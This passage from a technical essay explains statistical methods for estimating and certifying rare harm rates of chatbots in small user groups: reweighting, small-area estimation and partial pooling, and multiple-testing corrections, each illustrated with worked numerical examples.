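The saving depends on two further assumptions. The simulation must include every kind of conversation that real users have, and harm must occur as often with real users as with simulated users of the same type. If real users who only hint at suicide were harmed 12% of the time instead of 4%, the real rate would be 1.2%, above the ceiling. A developer can partly check these assumptions by running the same simulation on the model already in use and comparing the reweighted rate with that model's measured rate in the group. A match would support the prediction for the new model, though that model might respond differently to the simulator.

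Reweighting also reduces precision if the test concentrates on cases that are rare in practice. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) notes that most evaluations in this area have focused on emergencies. If 9,500 of 10,000 simulated conversations are emergencies, but only 5% of the group's real conversations are, the effective sample size after weighting is about 550.

Outside testers rarely have access to real traffic. Transluce has published MHUsage, a privacy-preserving dataset on how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health topics. Other testers could use it to choose better weights for their personas, as long as its categories match those personas and the users they care about resemble those in the data.

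Developers can also reuse real conversations, as Transluce describes in its essay *Toward a public science of model behavior*. OpenAI removes identifying details from users' conversations and has a model write a new response at a chosen point. The users' words are real, so no persona is needed. But this works best for a single response, because the user's later messages were replies to the old model. It also doesn't add any conversations from the rare group.

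## Small-area estimation: borrowing data from other groups

A national survey may reach thousands of people but only a handful in any one small town, yet a government that distributes money by town needs an estimate for each. Statistical agencies have for decades used *small-area estimation*, which improves the estimate for one town by using data from other towns. The "area" can be any part of a population with little data, so a developer can apply the same method to a rare group of users.

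An agency can estimate a town's average income in three ways:

- The *direct estimate* uses only the town's own respondents. It is right on average, but with ten respondents it varies widely from sample to sample.
- A *synthetic estimate* is a prediction from a model fitted to all the towns, for example from local house prices. It is stable because it draws on the whole sample, but it is wrong for a town that departs from the general pattern.
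- A *composite estimate* is a weighted average of the other two.

Synthetic estimates are unpopular because their bias can be large, according to *Small Area Estimation of Health Outcomes* (2020). *New Important Developments in Small Area Estimation* (2013) adds that analysts usually can't measure that bias accurately for a given area, which makes it hard to choose the best weights for a composite estimate.

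In 1979, Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published the standard way to choose the weights. They estimated incomes in places with fewer than 1,000 residents from the 1970 US census, and their weighted estimates had a smaller average error than either the sample figures or county averages. Fay (2024), in *The Area-Level Model*, traces the idea to Stein's paradox, a result from the 1950s. When there are at least three averages to estimate, pulling the separate estimates towards a fixed value lowers the expected total squared error, whatever the true averages are. The estimate for a particular area can still get worse, because the result guarantees an improvement only in the total.

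### The Fay-Herriot formula

The model has two levels, written here for harm rates:

yᵢ = θᵢ + eᵢ

θᵢ = xᵢβ + vᵢ

- yᵢ is the direct estimate for group i, and θᵢ is the group's true harm rate.
- eᵢ is the sampling error, with a variance σᵢ² that the analyst treats as known.
- xᵢ stands for known facts about the group, such as its average conversation length, and β for the regression coefficients, which the analyst estimates from all groups.
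- vᵢ is the amount by which the group's true rate departs from the prediction. Its variance, σᵥ², also comes from the data on all groups.

The best estimate under this model is

γᵢ × yᵢ + (1 − γᵢ) × xᵢβ, where γᵢ = σᵥ² ÷ (σᵥ² + σᵢ²).

The weight γᵢ on the group's own data is high if the group has a large sample or if groups often depart from their predictions. Statisticians call this weighting *partial pooling*, or *shrinkage*, because it pulls each direct estimate towards the prediction.

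Suppose two of the group's 100 conversations in the running example are harmful, so the direct estimate is 2%. A regression across the service's other groups predicts 0.6%, and true rates typically differ from such predictions by 0.5 percentage points. The sampling error at a rate of about 1% is 1.0 points. The weight is then 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1.0) = 0.2, and the estimate is

0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.6% = 0.88%.

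If the model is right, the standard error falls from 1.0 points to 0.45. With more data and the same direct estimate, the group's own conversations take over:

| Group conversations | Weight on the direct estimate | Composite estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.88% |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 1.60% |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 1.95% |

The formula assumes that the direct estimates follow a normal distribution, which poorly describes a count that is usually zero or one. *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that statisticians have nonetheless applied it successfully to yes-or-no outcomes. When harms are rare, however, the group's 100 conversations may include no harmful ones. The usual estimate of the sampling variance is then zero, so γᵢ is 1 and the formula returns a harm rate of exactly 0%, with no pooling. The analyst can avoid this by estimating the variance from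 all groups together, or by modelling the counts directly.

### Versions for counts of harm

The simplest choice is the beta-binomial model used earlier for correlated conversations, with a separate harm rate for each group instead of each user. The groups' rates follow a beta distribution. An analyst uses the model as follows:

1. Count the harmful conversations, k, among the n labelled ones in each group.
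2. Find the parameters a and b of the beta distribution that best fit the counts across groups.
3. Estimate each group's rate as (a + k) ÷ (a + b + n).

If the fit gives a = 2 and b = 398, the average rate is 0.5% and the other groups' data carry as much weight as 400 of the group's own conversations. Two harmful conversations in 100 then give an estimate of 4 ÷ 500, or 0.8%, and none in 100 gives 2 ÷ 500, or 0.4%.

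*Mixed logistic regression* adds predictors. It works with log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), so that no prediction can fall below zero:

ln(pᵢ ÷ (1 − pᵢ)) = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ.

Here uᵢ is the group's departure from the prediction, usually drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. If τ is 0.5, about 95% of groups have odds of harm between 0.4 and 2.7 times the predicted odds. *Smoothed Model-Assisted Small Area Estimation* (2022) uses log-odds in a related way to estimate child mortality by region and year.

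*Multilevel regression with poststratification* also corrects for a sample whose make-up differs from the population's:

1. Divide the group into cells, such as adults and minors.
2. Fit a mixed logistic regression to all the labelled conversations.
3. Predict the harm rate in each cell.
4. Average the predictions, weighting each cell by its share of the group's production traffic.

Suppose minors have 30% of the group's real conversations but only 10% of the labelled ones, and the regression predicts a harm rate of 2% for minors and 0.8% for adults. The average is 0.92% when weighted by the sample's proportions, which is below the 1% ceiling, but 1.16% when weighted by the real ones. Weighting by the real proportions resembles the reweighting of simulated rates, except that the cell rates here come from real conversations. But if only ten of the labelled conversations are from minors, the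 2% depends almost entirely on the regression.

### Tests on AI systems

The main published tests of these methods on AI systems estimated accuracy, error rates or response quality. None estimated a rate of harm, and most of the outcomes they measured were far more common than the harms discussed here.

In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) used data from every group to model the scores that a medical prediction model gives to patients, then calculated each group's performance from the fitted scores. In simulated heart-risk data and real hospital records, this method was generally more accurate than direct estimation, especially in small groups. But it was less accurate when performance depended on combinations of traits and the fitted model ignored them. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend testing the fit on held-out data in each group, and using the direct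 estimate where the fit is poor. The method's intervals were also slightly too narrow.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) models the performance figure itself, so the method also works for systems that don't produce scores. The researchers tested it on a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They divided a sample of 5,000 patients by race, age and gender into 32 groups. Nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 patients, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80.

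The regression includes a term for each trait and one for each exact combination, with a penalty that shrinks terms the data do not support. With no penalty, it reproduces the direct estimates, and with a very large one, it gives every group the same value. Herlihy and colleagues chose the penalty by cross-validation, which tests each setting on held-out data. They then compared the regression's estimates with the true values from about 74,000 hospital admissions. For six measures of performance, the average error was substantially lower than for direct estimates, and they describe the improvement in groups of 25 or fewer as "particularly dramatic". Simple shrinkage without any predictors did about as well. The regression's 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, averaged over all groups, and were up to 20% narrower than the direct ones.

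In a second test, on speech recognition, the direct estimates showed the most errors for Black men and the fewest for white women. The regression moved both estimates towards the average, which made the system look better for Black men. The size of that correction may be right, since extreme estimates are often partly due to chance, but a safety auditor should know that the method tends to lower the highest error estimates.

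*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that fits mixed logistic and beta-binomial models to test results. The paper recommends partial pooling especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. In another, AI agents attempted each task ten times and mostly either passed all ten attempts or failed all ten. A beta-binomial model fit this pattern much better than a model that allowed less variation between tasks.

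Two features of HiBayES would be risky for rare groups. First, one of its example priors assumes that categories typically differ by only about a tenth in their odds of success. The gap between coding and reasoning was far larger. Thousands of questions were enough to override the prior there, but 100 conversations might not be. Second, Luettgau and colleagues call two models equivalent if the narrower posterior interval lies inside the wider one. If a developer applied this rule to the group's 100 harmless conversations, the small sample would produce a wide interval, from zero to about 3%. That interval would contain the narrow one for everyone else, so the group would count as equivalent to other users.

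In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) applied mixed models to 22 language models on three benchmarks. They borrowed information across test questions instead of user groups. When estimating accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, mixed models gave narrower intervals than simpler methods but required more assumptions, some of which an evaluator can check. Mixed models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In one example, language models averaged about 83% both on questions about tables and on questions about logical fallacies. Results on the table questions were more consistent when the same question was repeated, but varied more from one question to another. An evaluator would therefore gain more from adding new table questions than from repeating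 the old ones.

In the most recent test, *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) took 20,000 chatbot responses, treated GPT-4's ratings as the truth, and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to leave feedback when dissatisfied. After they sorted the responses by topic, 62.5% were satisfactory, but only 26% of the feedback was positive. A beta-binomial model that pooled the topics and weighted them by their real shares estimated that 36% of responses were satisfactory. In 50 simulated runs, its 95% interval never contained the true share. Pooling could not correct the bias because dissatisfied users were over-represented in nearly every topic.

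A version with rough prior knowledge of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond gave an estimate of 55%, and its interval contained the true value in all 50 runs. But the interval was about 40 percentage points wide, too wide to be useful for a 1% ceiling. The sorting step had also discarded 49% of the responses because their prompts did not fit any dense cluster. In real traffic, a rare group's conversations could easily be among those discarded.

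### How pooling hides a failing group

Suppose the service has many other groups, and their harm rates fit a beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 999. The average is 0.1%, and 95% of groups are below 0.3%. An update then raises the rate in the group of interest to 10%, and ten of its 100 conversations are harmful. The direct estimate is 10%, but the pooled estimate is

(1 + 10) ÷ (1,000 + 100) = 1.0%,

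which is exactly the rate the service tolerates. The upper bound on the pooled estimate is about 1.5%, while the group's own data give a lower bound of 5.5%. Even if all 100 conversations were harmful, the pooled estimate would be only 9.2%.

More data corrects the pooled estimate only slowly. If 10% of 1,000 labelled conversations from the group are harmful, the pooled estimate is still only 5%. A less extreme failure takes longer to detect. If 2% of the group's conversations are harmful, twice the 1% the service tolerates, the pooled estimate does not reach 1% until the service has labelled 900 of the group's conversations.

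The calculation is correct if the group is *exchangeable* with the others, meaning that nothing known about it beforehand, apart from the predictors, suggests that its rate will be unusual. Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, make the same assumption when they pool groups of patients in drug trials. They consider it reasonable in many trials because doctors often have no reason to expect a drug to work differently in one region than in another. But a developer studies users in a manic episode because there is reason to think that a chatbot may fail them in particular, and a prior learned from all the other groups ignores that reason.

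Borrowing data from other groups can reverse the direction of a group's estimate. The GALLIUM trial, for example, compared two treatments for a type of lymphoma in 1,202 patients. Overall, the new treatment cut the rate of progression or death by 34%. In the group with the lowest-risk disease, which had only 40 such events, the direct estimate was a 17% increase, with a 95% interval from a 37% decrease to a 119% increase. Wolbers and colleagues applied six versions of shrinkage to this group, and all six gave a decrease, ranging from 11% to 32%. Nobody knows which estimate is closest to the truth, but readers who saw only a pooled estimate would not learn that the estimate from the group's own data was an increase.

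### Making room for an unusual group

A prior with heavier tails allows a few groups to be very different from the rest. Suppose a mixed logistic regression predicts a rate of 0.1% for the group, and departures from that prediction have a normal distribution with τ = 0.5. Ten harmful conversations in 100 then give an estimate of about 0.9%, almost as misleading as before. A Cauchy distribution of the same scale, which has much heavier tails, gives about 9%. With either distribution, the estimate for a group with one harmful conversation in 100 stays below 0.2%, so the heavier tails have little effect on estimates for ordinary groups.

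Heavier-tailed priors help less when a group's failure is moderate. Wolbers and colleagues simulated trials in which a drug worked in every group except one. They used a *horseshoe* prior, which shrinks most differences almost to zero but leaves large ones mostly intact. The failing group differed from the overall result by only about two standard errors, which is easy to mistake for noise. As a result, the 95% intervals from the horseshoe models contained the group's true value only 73% to 81% of the time. The figure was 82% to 93% for models with a normal prior that included one patient characteristic at a time, and 95% for direct estimates.

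A simpler precaution is to fit the prior to all groups, including the suspect one. If 19 groups have a rate of 0.1% and one has 10%, a beta distribution with the same mean and variance carries only as much weight as about 12 conversations, so the failing group's estimate is 9.0%. But the other 19 groups then get almost no benefit from pooling. Among thousands of groups, a single failure would also widen the distribution much less.

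Adding better predictors to the model addresses the cause. If long conversations make failures more likely and the group has long conversations, a model that includes conversation length will predict a higher failure rate for that group. A developer can also use each group's failure rate in tests with simulated users as a predictor. The regression estimates how the simulated and real rates are related, so the two need not be equal. But the prediction will be wrong for a group whose simulated users are much less realistic than those of other groups.

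If the analyst has good reason in advance to expect a group to differ, they can leave it out of the pooling. Wolbers and colleagues' software allows this, for example with patients who have a biomarker linked to the drug's target. They also recommend showing pooled and direct estimates side by side. In the running example, any reader who saw 1% next to 10% would know that something was wrong.

The analyst can also check how improbable the group's data are under the fitted model. With the prior from the other groups, ten or more harmful conversations should occur in about one in 40 billion samples of 100. A count that high is overwhelming evidence that the group does not belong with the others, and the analyst should stop pooling it. The check is weaker for smaller failures. Two or more harmful conversations should occur in 0.8% of samples, so among several hundred groups that do belong together,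 a few would reach that count by chance.

Developers should also check how often the intervals contain the true rate, but an average over groups isn't enough. If the intervals are right for 99 groups and always wrong for the one failing group, average coverage is still 99%. A more demanding test is to take a large group whose rate is well established, relabel harmless conversations as harmful until the rate is 10%, draw 100 conversations from the group, and check whether the method detects the increase.

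### Direct estimates mislead too

Without pooling, estimates from small samples would again be unreliable. Suppose 100 groups all have a true harm rate of 0.1%, and the service labels 100 conversations from each. In about 90 groups it finds no harm and estimates 0%. In the other nine or ten it finds at least one harmful conversation and estimates 1% or more, at least ten times the true rate. With the prior from the running example, nearly all the pooled estimates are 0.09% or 0.18%. Their average error is 0.016 percentage points, compared with 0.18 for the direct estimates.

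If one of the 100 groups has a rate of 10%, the pooled estimate for it is too low by nine percentage points on average. But the average error over all 100 groups is 0.11 points with pooling, compared with 0.20 without it. Pooling would therefore look better in a study that compares methods by average error, even though it hides the high rate in that one group. Most of the evidence for these methods, including the results of Herlihy and colleagues, consists of such averages.

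The simulations by Wolbers and colleagues are more informative, because they also recorded whether each method found the group in which the drug failed. That group had the worst direct estimate in 51% of the simulated trials, and the worst pooled estimate in 63% to 67%. The direct estimate for whichever group looked worst overstated the rate of bad outcomes with the drug, relative to the comparison treatment, by about a third on average. The pooled estimates for the worst-looking group were much closer to the truth, and their intervals contained the true value 89% to 93% of the time, compared with 81% for the direct estimates. Pooling understated the problem in the failing group but identified that group more often. The failing group contained 30% of the patients, so this advantage might not carry over to much smaller groups.

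### Ranking, planning and certification

Pooling is useful for ranking groups for further investigation. If one group has one harmful conversation out of five and another has ten out of 100, the direct estimates put the smaller group first, at 20%. The pooled estimates, 0.2% and 1.0%, sensibly put the larger group first. But pooling can push a small group too far down the list. A group with three harmful conversations out of ten has a pooled estimate of 0.4%, slightly lower than that of a group with eight out of 1,000, even though under the model three or more out of ten should occur in fewer than one in a million samples. A developer should therefore investigate the groups with the most surprising data as well as those with the highest pooled estimates.

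A developer who wants to depend less on the other groups can use the same models to see where new labels would help most. In the Fay-Herriot example, the weight on the group's own data is n ÷ (n + 400), where n is the number of labelled conversations from that group. The service would need 400 labelled conversations for the group's own data to count for half of the estimate, and 3,600 for 90%.

Pooled estimates are also suitable for describing many groups at once, provided that the groups are broadly alike or the predictors explain their differences. For example, a developer allocating reviewers or predicting the total number of harmful conversations needs a lower average error across groups.

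Certifying that a particular group is safe is different, because the other groups, like any strong prior, can supply most of the reassurance. With the beta distribution from the earlier example (a = 2, b = 398), 100 harmless conversations instead of 299 are enough to bring the group's upper bound to 0.95%, below the 1% ceiling. But a group with a true rate of 1% would pass this shorter test 37% of the time instead of 5%. The test is only safe if groups with such high rates are as rare as the model implies, and data from other groups cannot establish that for a group the developer has singled out as vulnerable. A developer who wants to certify the group should therefore also require the upper bound from the group's own conversations alone to fall below the ceiling.

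## What goes wrong when many groups are examined at once

A developer who checks one vulnerable group will usually want to check others, and the number of groups grows quickly when traits are crossed. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, give a European example. Three yes-or-no traits, a three-valued gender category, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities produce

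2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups,

before anyone adds age. If the running example's 100,000 conversations came equally from all of them, each group would have about 39. An auditor who also looks at broader groups, such as everybody of one nationality, has 14,039 to examine, and many of them overlap.

### False alarms and exaggerated harm rates

Suppose an auditor tests 100 equally safe groups, and each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the groups do not overlap, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, and the auditor should expect five. The risk is lower for rare harms because the counts are whole numbers. The test in the running example flags a group if at least two of its 100 conversations are harmful. A group with the outside rate of 0.1% reaches that count only 0.5% of the time, but the chance of at least one false alarm among 100 such groups is 37%.

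The worst-looking group also tends to look worse than it is. Take 50 groups with 100 conversations each and a true harm rate of 2% in every group. Any one group has a 1.55% chance of showing six or more harmful conversations, so the chance that the worst group shows 6% or more is

1 − (1 − 0.0155)^50 = 54%.

On average, the worst group has an observed rate of 5.7%, nearly three times its true rate, while six or seven groups show no harm. For a group with an observed rate of 6%, the ordinary 95% lower bound is 2.6%, which is above the true rate.

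The classic warning comes from ISIS-2, a trial that gave aspirin or a placebo to more than 17,000 patients with a suspected heart attack. Aspirin cut vascular deaths in the first month by 23%. The investigators then divided the patients by star sign. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, gives the counts:

| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
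| The other ten signs | 654 | 869 |
| All | 804 | 1,016 |

Aspirin seemed useless for people born under Libra or Gemini, and it seemed to halve mortality among Capricorns. The investigators had picked out the two least promising of the 12 signs and combined them. There are 66 possible pairs of signs, but the difference between this pair and the other ten signs would be significant in a test that treated the pair as the only one considered. Peto argues that doctors often believe subgroup results that are statistically no more reliable than these.

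Peto suggests giving more weight to the overall result than to the subgroup's own. Like partial pooling, this suits groups that nobody expects to differ. Two of Peto's other suggestions suit safety work better. One is to name a single group in advance, together with the direction of the expected difference, and the other is to check whether a related but more common outcome shows the same pattern. For example, a study of replies that encourage suicide could also look at replies that overlook a sign of distress, which are probably more common.

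### Corrections and what they guarantee

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted risk of error among the tests. With 100 groups, the auditor runs each test at 0.05% instead of 5%, and the chance of even one false alarm is then at most 5%, however much the groups overlap. The correction costs power. This table shows the chance of flagging a failing group with 100 conversations when the acceptable rate is 0.1%:

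| | One group tested | 100 groups | 2,592 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations needed for a flag | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| True harm rate 1% | 26% | 8% | 2% |
| True harm rate 3% | 81% | 58% | 35% |
| True harm rate 10% | >99.9% | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The correction hardly affects the detection of an extreme failure, but it hides most failures at ten times the acceptable rate.

The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* controls the *false discovery rate*, which is the share of flags that are false, averaged over many audits. It works with p-values, where a group's p-value is the probability that an acceptable group would look at least this bad by chance. For 100 groups and a false discovery rate of 5%, the auditor:

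1. sorts the p-values from smallest to largest;
2. compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/100, the next with 0.05 × 2/100, and so on;
3. finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and flags that group and all those before it.

Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0008, 0.0012, 0.0019 and 0.0024, and the rest are above 0.05. Benjamini-Hochberg flags all five groups, while Bonferroni flags only the one with 0.0002. But Benjamini-Hochberg's 5% guarantee applies to the list as a whole, not to each group on it. If 20 groups clearly fail, the p-value limit for the next one is 1.05%, which is 21 times as lenient as Bonferroni's. A flag near the end of such a list is therefore weaker evidence than the 5% suggests.

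Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, because a test of all women and a test of women under 25 partly use the same people. Cherian and Candès take advantage of the overlap with a *bootstrap*, which draws new samples from the auditor's own data. For each new sample, they recalculate every group's result and record the largest deviation from the original result in any group, after adjusting for group size. The 95th percentile of these largest deviations sets the margin for all the bounds. In large samples, the bounds all hold at once with 95% confidence, including the bound for whichever group looks worst. In simulations with 100 or 200 observations, bounds meant to hold together 90% of the time did so 81% to 87% of the time.

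This method gives very wide margins for very small groups. In Cherian and Candès' examples, the adjustment for group size stops at 1% of the sample. By their formula, the margin for a group with a 0.1% share is then about 30 times as wide as it would be if the adjustment continued. A developer would do better to use the exact bound and Bonferroni for such a group. Cherian and Candès also prove that Benjamini-Hochberg works for overlapping groups in large samples with yes-or-no outcomes, but the proof again assumes that no group is vanishingly small.

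Partial pooling reduces the exaggeration of the worst group's rate, but it does not guarantee any limit on false alarms.

No correction helps if the test compares a group with the wrong baseline. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, had language models answer questionnaires about 10,000 invented Indian personas and examined 738 pairs of traits. Many audits report a special bias against a combination of traits, such as Muslim women, if the model treats it worse than either trait alone. But if a model attributes more anxiety to women and more depression to Muslims, Muslim women meet this criterion because the two effects add up. In 150 artificial datasets in which traits never interacted, the criterion produced an average of 66 false flags per dataset. Rahul and colleagues instead compared each combination with the sum of its separate effects and limited the risk of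 any false flag to 5%. Their method averaged 0.09 false flags per dataset. It did worse when they rounded the answers to the questionnaire's scale, raising a false flag in about a fifth of datasets.

Their method tests whether traits interact. Interaction is irrelevant to a ceiling on a group's harm rate, because people who face two separate biases are harmed by both even if the effects only add up.

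### Why measured disparity is too high

Developers often condense the results for many groups into one number, such as the gap between the best and worst groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six such measures and found that all of them exaggerate the disparity, because chance spreads the groups' results apart even when their true rates are equal. For the variance, the exaggeration has a simple formula:

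expected variance of measured rates = variance of true rates + average sampling variance.

In the example of 50 groups at 2%, the true rates do not vary. Each group's sampling variance is 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 100, so the measured rates have a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. Subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of the measured rates removes the bias.

A bootstrap interval for the variance needs a further correction, because every resample adds chance variation to data that already contain some. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract almost twice the sampling variance from each resampled result. In their simulations of 5,000 people in 100 groups whose true rates differed, the 95% intervals contained the true variance 10% to 15% of the time without a correction, 60% to 68% with the single correction and 93% to 95% with the double correction. When the groups'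 true rates were equal, only the double-corrected intervals ever contained the true variance of zero.

The correction changed the conclusion for a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. The share of high earners whom the model recognised had seemed to differ clearly between racial groups and between age groups, but after the correction the intervals for these differences included zero.

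Even an unbiased estimate of the variance between groups is a poor guide to the worst group's harm rate. A true standard deviation of 1.4 points could arise because many groups differ slightly, or because one group has a harm rate of 10% and the other 49 have rates of 0.1%.

### What a claim about 100 groups requires

Claiming that the bounds for many groups are all correct takes more data per group than claiming that any one of them is. Suppose a developer publishes an upper bound of 1% for each of 100 groups and wants 95% confidence that all 100 bounds are correct. With a Bonferroni correction, each bound needs 99.95% confidence. If no harm turns up in n conversations with a group, 0.99^n has to be at most 0.0005, which takes 757 conversations per group instead of the 299 needed for a single bound at 95% confidence. For a group with only 100 conversations, all harmless, the correction raises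 the bound from 2.95% to 7.3%. The requirement grows slowly with the number of groups, reaching 1,081 conversations per group for 2,592 groups.

The single claim "every group is below 1%" needs no correction for multiple tests if the developer makes it only when all 100 groups pass. If one group has a rate of 1%, the developer makes a false claim only if that group passes its own test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) explains that there is only one opportunity for this error, however many tests are run. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) applies the same rule to software updates that must be no worse on any of several measures.

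So 299 harmless conversations per group would be enough evidence, but even a very safe model would almost never produce them. If every group's true rate is 0.1%, each has a 74% chance of passing, and the chance that all 100 pass is about one in ten trillion. Even with ten groups it is only 5%. Allowing some harmful conversations in larger samples helps a great deal:

| Harmful conversations allowed per group | Conversations per group | Chance that one group passes | Chance that all 100 pass |
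|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | almost 0% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 7% |
| 3 | 773 | 99.2% | 45% |
| 4 | 913 | 99.75% | 78% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 99.92% | 93% |

The last row takes about 105,000 labelled conversations, or 3,500 hours of reading. It also depends on the groups being very safe. If every group's true rate were 0.2%, still a fifth of the ceiling, the chance that all 100 pass would fall from 93% to 13%. (These figures assume that the groups do not overlap.)

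*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates* mentions that researchers may loosen the individual tests to make up for low power. That would be dangerous in a safety claim, because if 99 groups are safe and one is not, the unsafe group only has to pass its own loosened test to be declared safe.

A developer whose model fails in a few groups may want to publish a list of the groups that passed. The list makes a separate claim about each group, so each one needs the 757 conversations. If ten groups each have a true failure rate of 1% and the developer tests each with 299 conversations, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them ends up on the list.

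A claim about one group named before testing needs no correction merely because the developer also tested 99 others. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) points out that running more tests raises the chance that at least one result is wrong, but not the chance that any particular result is wrong. A correction is needed if the developer singles out a group because of its result.

### Groups chosen after seeing the data

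An auditor might notice that a model's failures cluster among people who write late at night about money. The auditor cannot use the same conversations to confirm this pattern, because nobody can count the other patterns the auditor might have noticed instead. With a fresh sample, the auditor tests only one group, and the ordinary 5% threshold applies. Cherian and Candès recommend splitting the data in advance, using one part to find suspicious groups and the other to test them.

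The same caution applies to readers who pick the most striking result from a long list. In a reanalysis of COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts reoffending, Tang and colleagues conclude with 90% confidence that its "high-risk" labels were correct less often for white women under 25 than on average, by at least 15.4 percentage points. They calculated each group's bound separately, so that confidence level applies for a reader who would have looked at young white women anyway, but not for one who chose them because their bound was the most extreme.

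Following up with fresh data can also find more failures than one strict test. Suppose the auditor labels 100 conversations from each of 100 groups and follows up every group with at least one harmful conversation. If the acceptable rate is 0.1%, nine or ten acceptable groups will qualify by chance. The auditor then labels 300 new conversations from each of these groups and confirms a failure only if at least three are harmful. This takes about 12,900 labels. Spending the same number equally, with a Bonferroni correction, gives a similar risk of about 3% that any confirmed failure is false, but much less power:

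| True rate in a failing group | Chance of detection, equal samples | Chance of detection, with follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 37% |
| 3% | 75% | 95% |

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured how much a fresh sample reduces false reports. They searched for patterns in the errors of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, after shuffling the errors so that any pattern was due to chance. On one set of questions, their own search method found at least one false pattern 23% of the time. Requiring the pattern to reappear in separate data cut this to 8.5%. With Benjamini-Hochberg, the same requirement cut the rate from 4.6% to 1.4%. But each half of the data contained only 55 to 80 examples, and in simulations of that size their method confirmed real differences of 5 to 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to reach 36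 to 47 points for an 80% chance of confirmation.

Rankings of groups can be even less stable. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, ranked 158 groups of intensive-care patients by the difference in two models' accuracy and the patients' risk of death. The ranking barely correlated (0.032) with the size of the accuracy difference in a separate part of the data. Some of the mismatch may arise because only the ranking took mortality into account.

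### When a real failure stays hidden

Adu Bonsu's audit also shows the opposite danger, which is too little statistical power. It included 50,650 patients, but only 31% of the groups defined by two traits, and none of those defined by three, were large enough for adequate power. The 581 heart patients aged 80 or over had the highest score, but the audit could not classify them or any other group as high priority, with or without a correction for multiple tests.

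Some groups are too small for any test to help. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) describes a content-moderation system that wrongly flagged two of 12 harmless items whose language it could not identify, compared with four of 46 in English. A test comparing the two rates would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true rate for the unidentified languages were around 45% to 50%. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates the smallest disparity that can be detected at each group size. By the same reasoning, if half of all people get a bad outcome, a group needs at least five members for even a 100% rate to be significant, and at least 11 after a Bonferroni correction for 100 groups.

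One proposal for dealing with small groups, which Himmelreich and colleagues criticise, makes the problem worse. The method, by Kearns and colleagues, multiplies each group's disparity by the group's share of the population before comparing the result with the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1%, a group that makes up less than 1% of users could never be flagged, however large its disparity.

Planning which groups to test protects power better. In the running example, an auditor who names up to ten groups beforehand loses no power to the Bonferroni correction, because two harmful conversations out of 100 are still enough to flag a group. An auditor who wants to test all 100 groups can divide the 5% unequally. If the group of greatest concern gets half of it, two harmful conversations are still enough to flag that group, and the other 99 groups require three each, as they would under an equal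 division. The auditor has to fix the division before seeing the results.

### Whether false alarms are cheaper than misses

Himmelreich and colleagues contrast an "optimist", who presumes a model acceptable until the data prove otherwise, with a "pessimist", who presumes the reverse. When the ceiling on the rate of harmful conversations is 1% and a group supplies only 100 conversations, the presumption decides the result. The optimist would still accept the model after three harmful conversations, while the pessimist would reject it even after none.

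The case for tolerating false alarms is that they do less harm than missed problems. If the service can identify the group's members, checking an alarm against 300 new conversations takes about ten hours. Missing an update that raises the group's harm rate to 10% would mean 1,000 harmful conversations a day at a service that handles ten million conversations a day.

Tang and colleagues measured how much sensitivity an auditor can gain by accepting more false alarms. They simulated audits of 26 groups with about 38 observations each and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5%. When half the groups exceeded the tolerance by a quarter of a standard deviation, their most sensitive screening test found 58% of those groups, while the test meant to certify violations found 19%. About 16% of the screening test's flags were false, compared with 4% of the certification test's. But when every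 group was exactly at the tolerance, the screening test flagged at least one group in 90% of audits, compared with 5% for the certification test. Tang and colleagues do not claim that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps its guarantee for the screening test.

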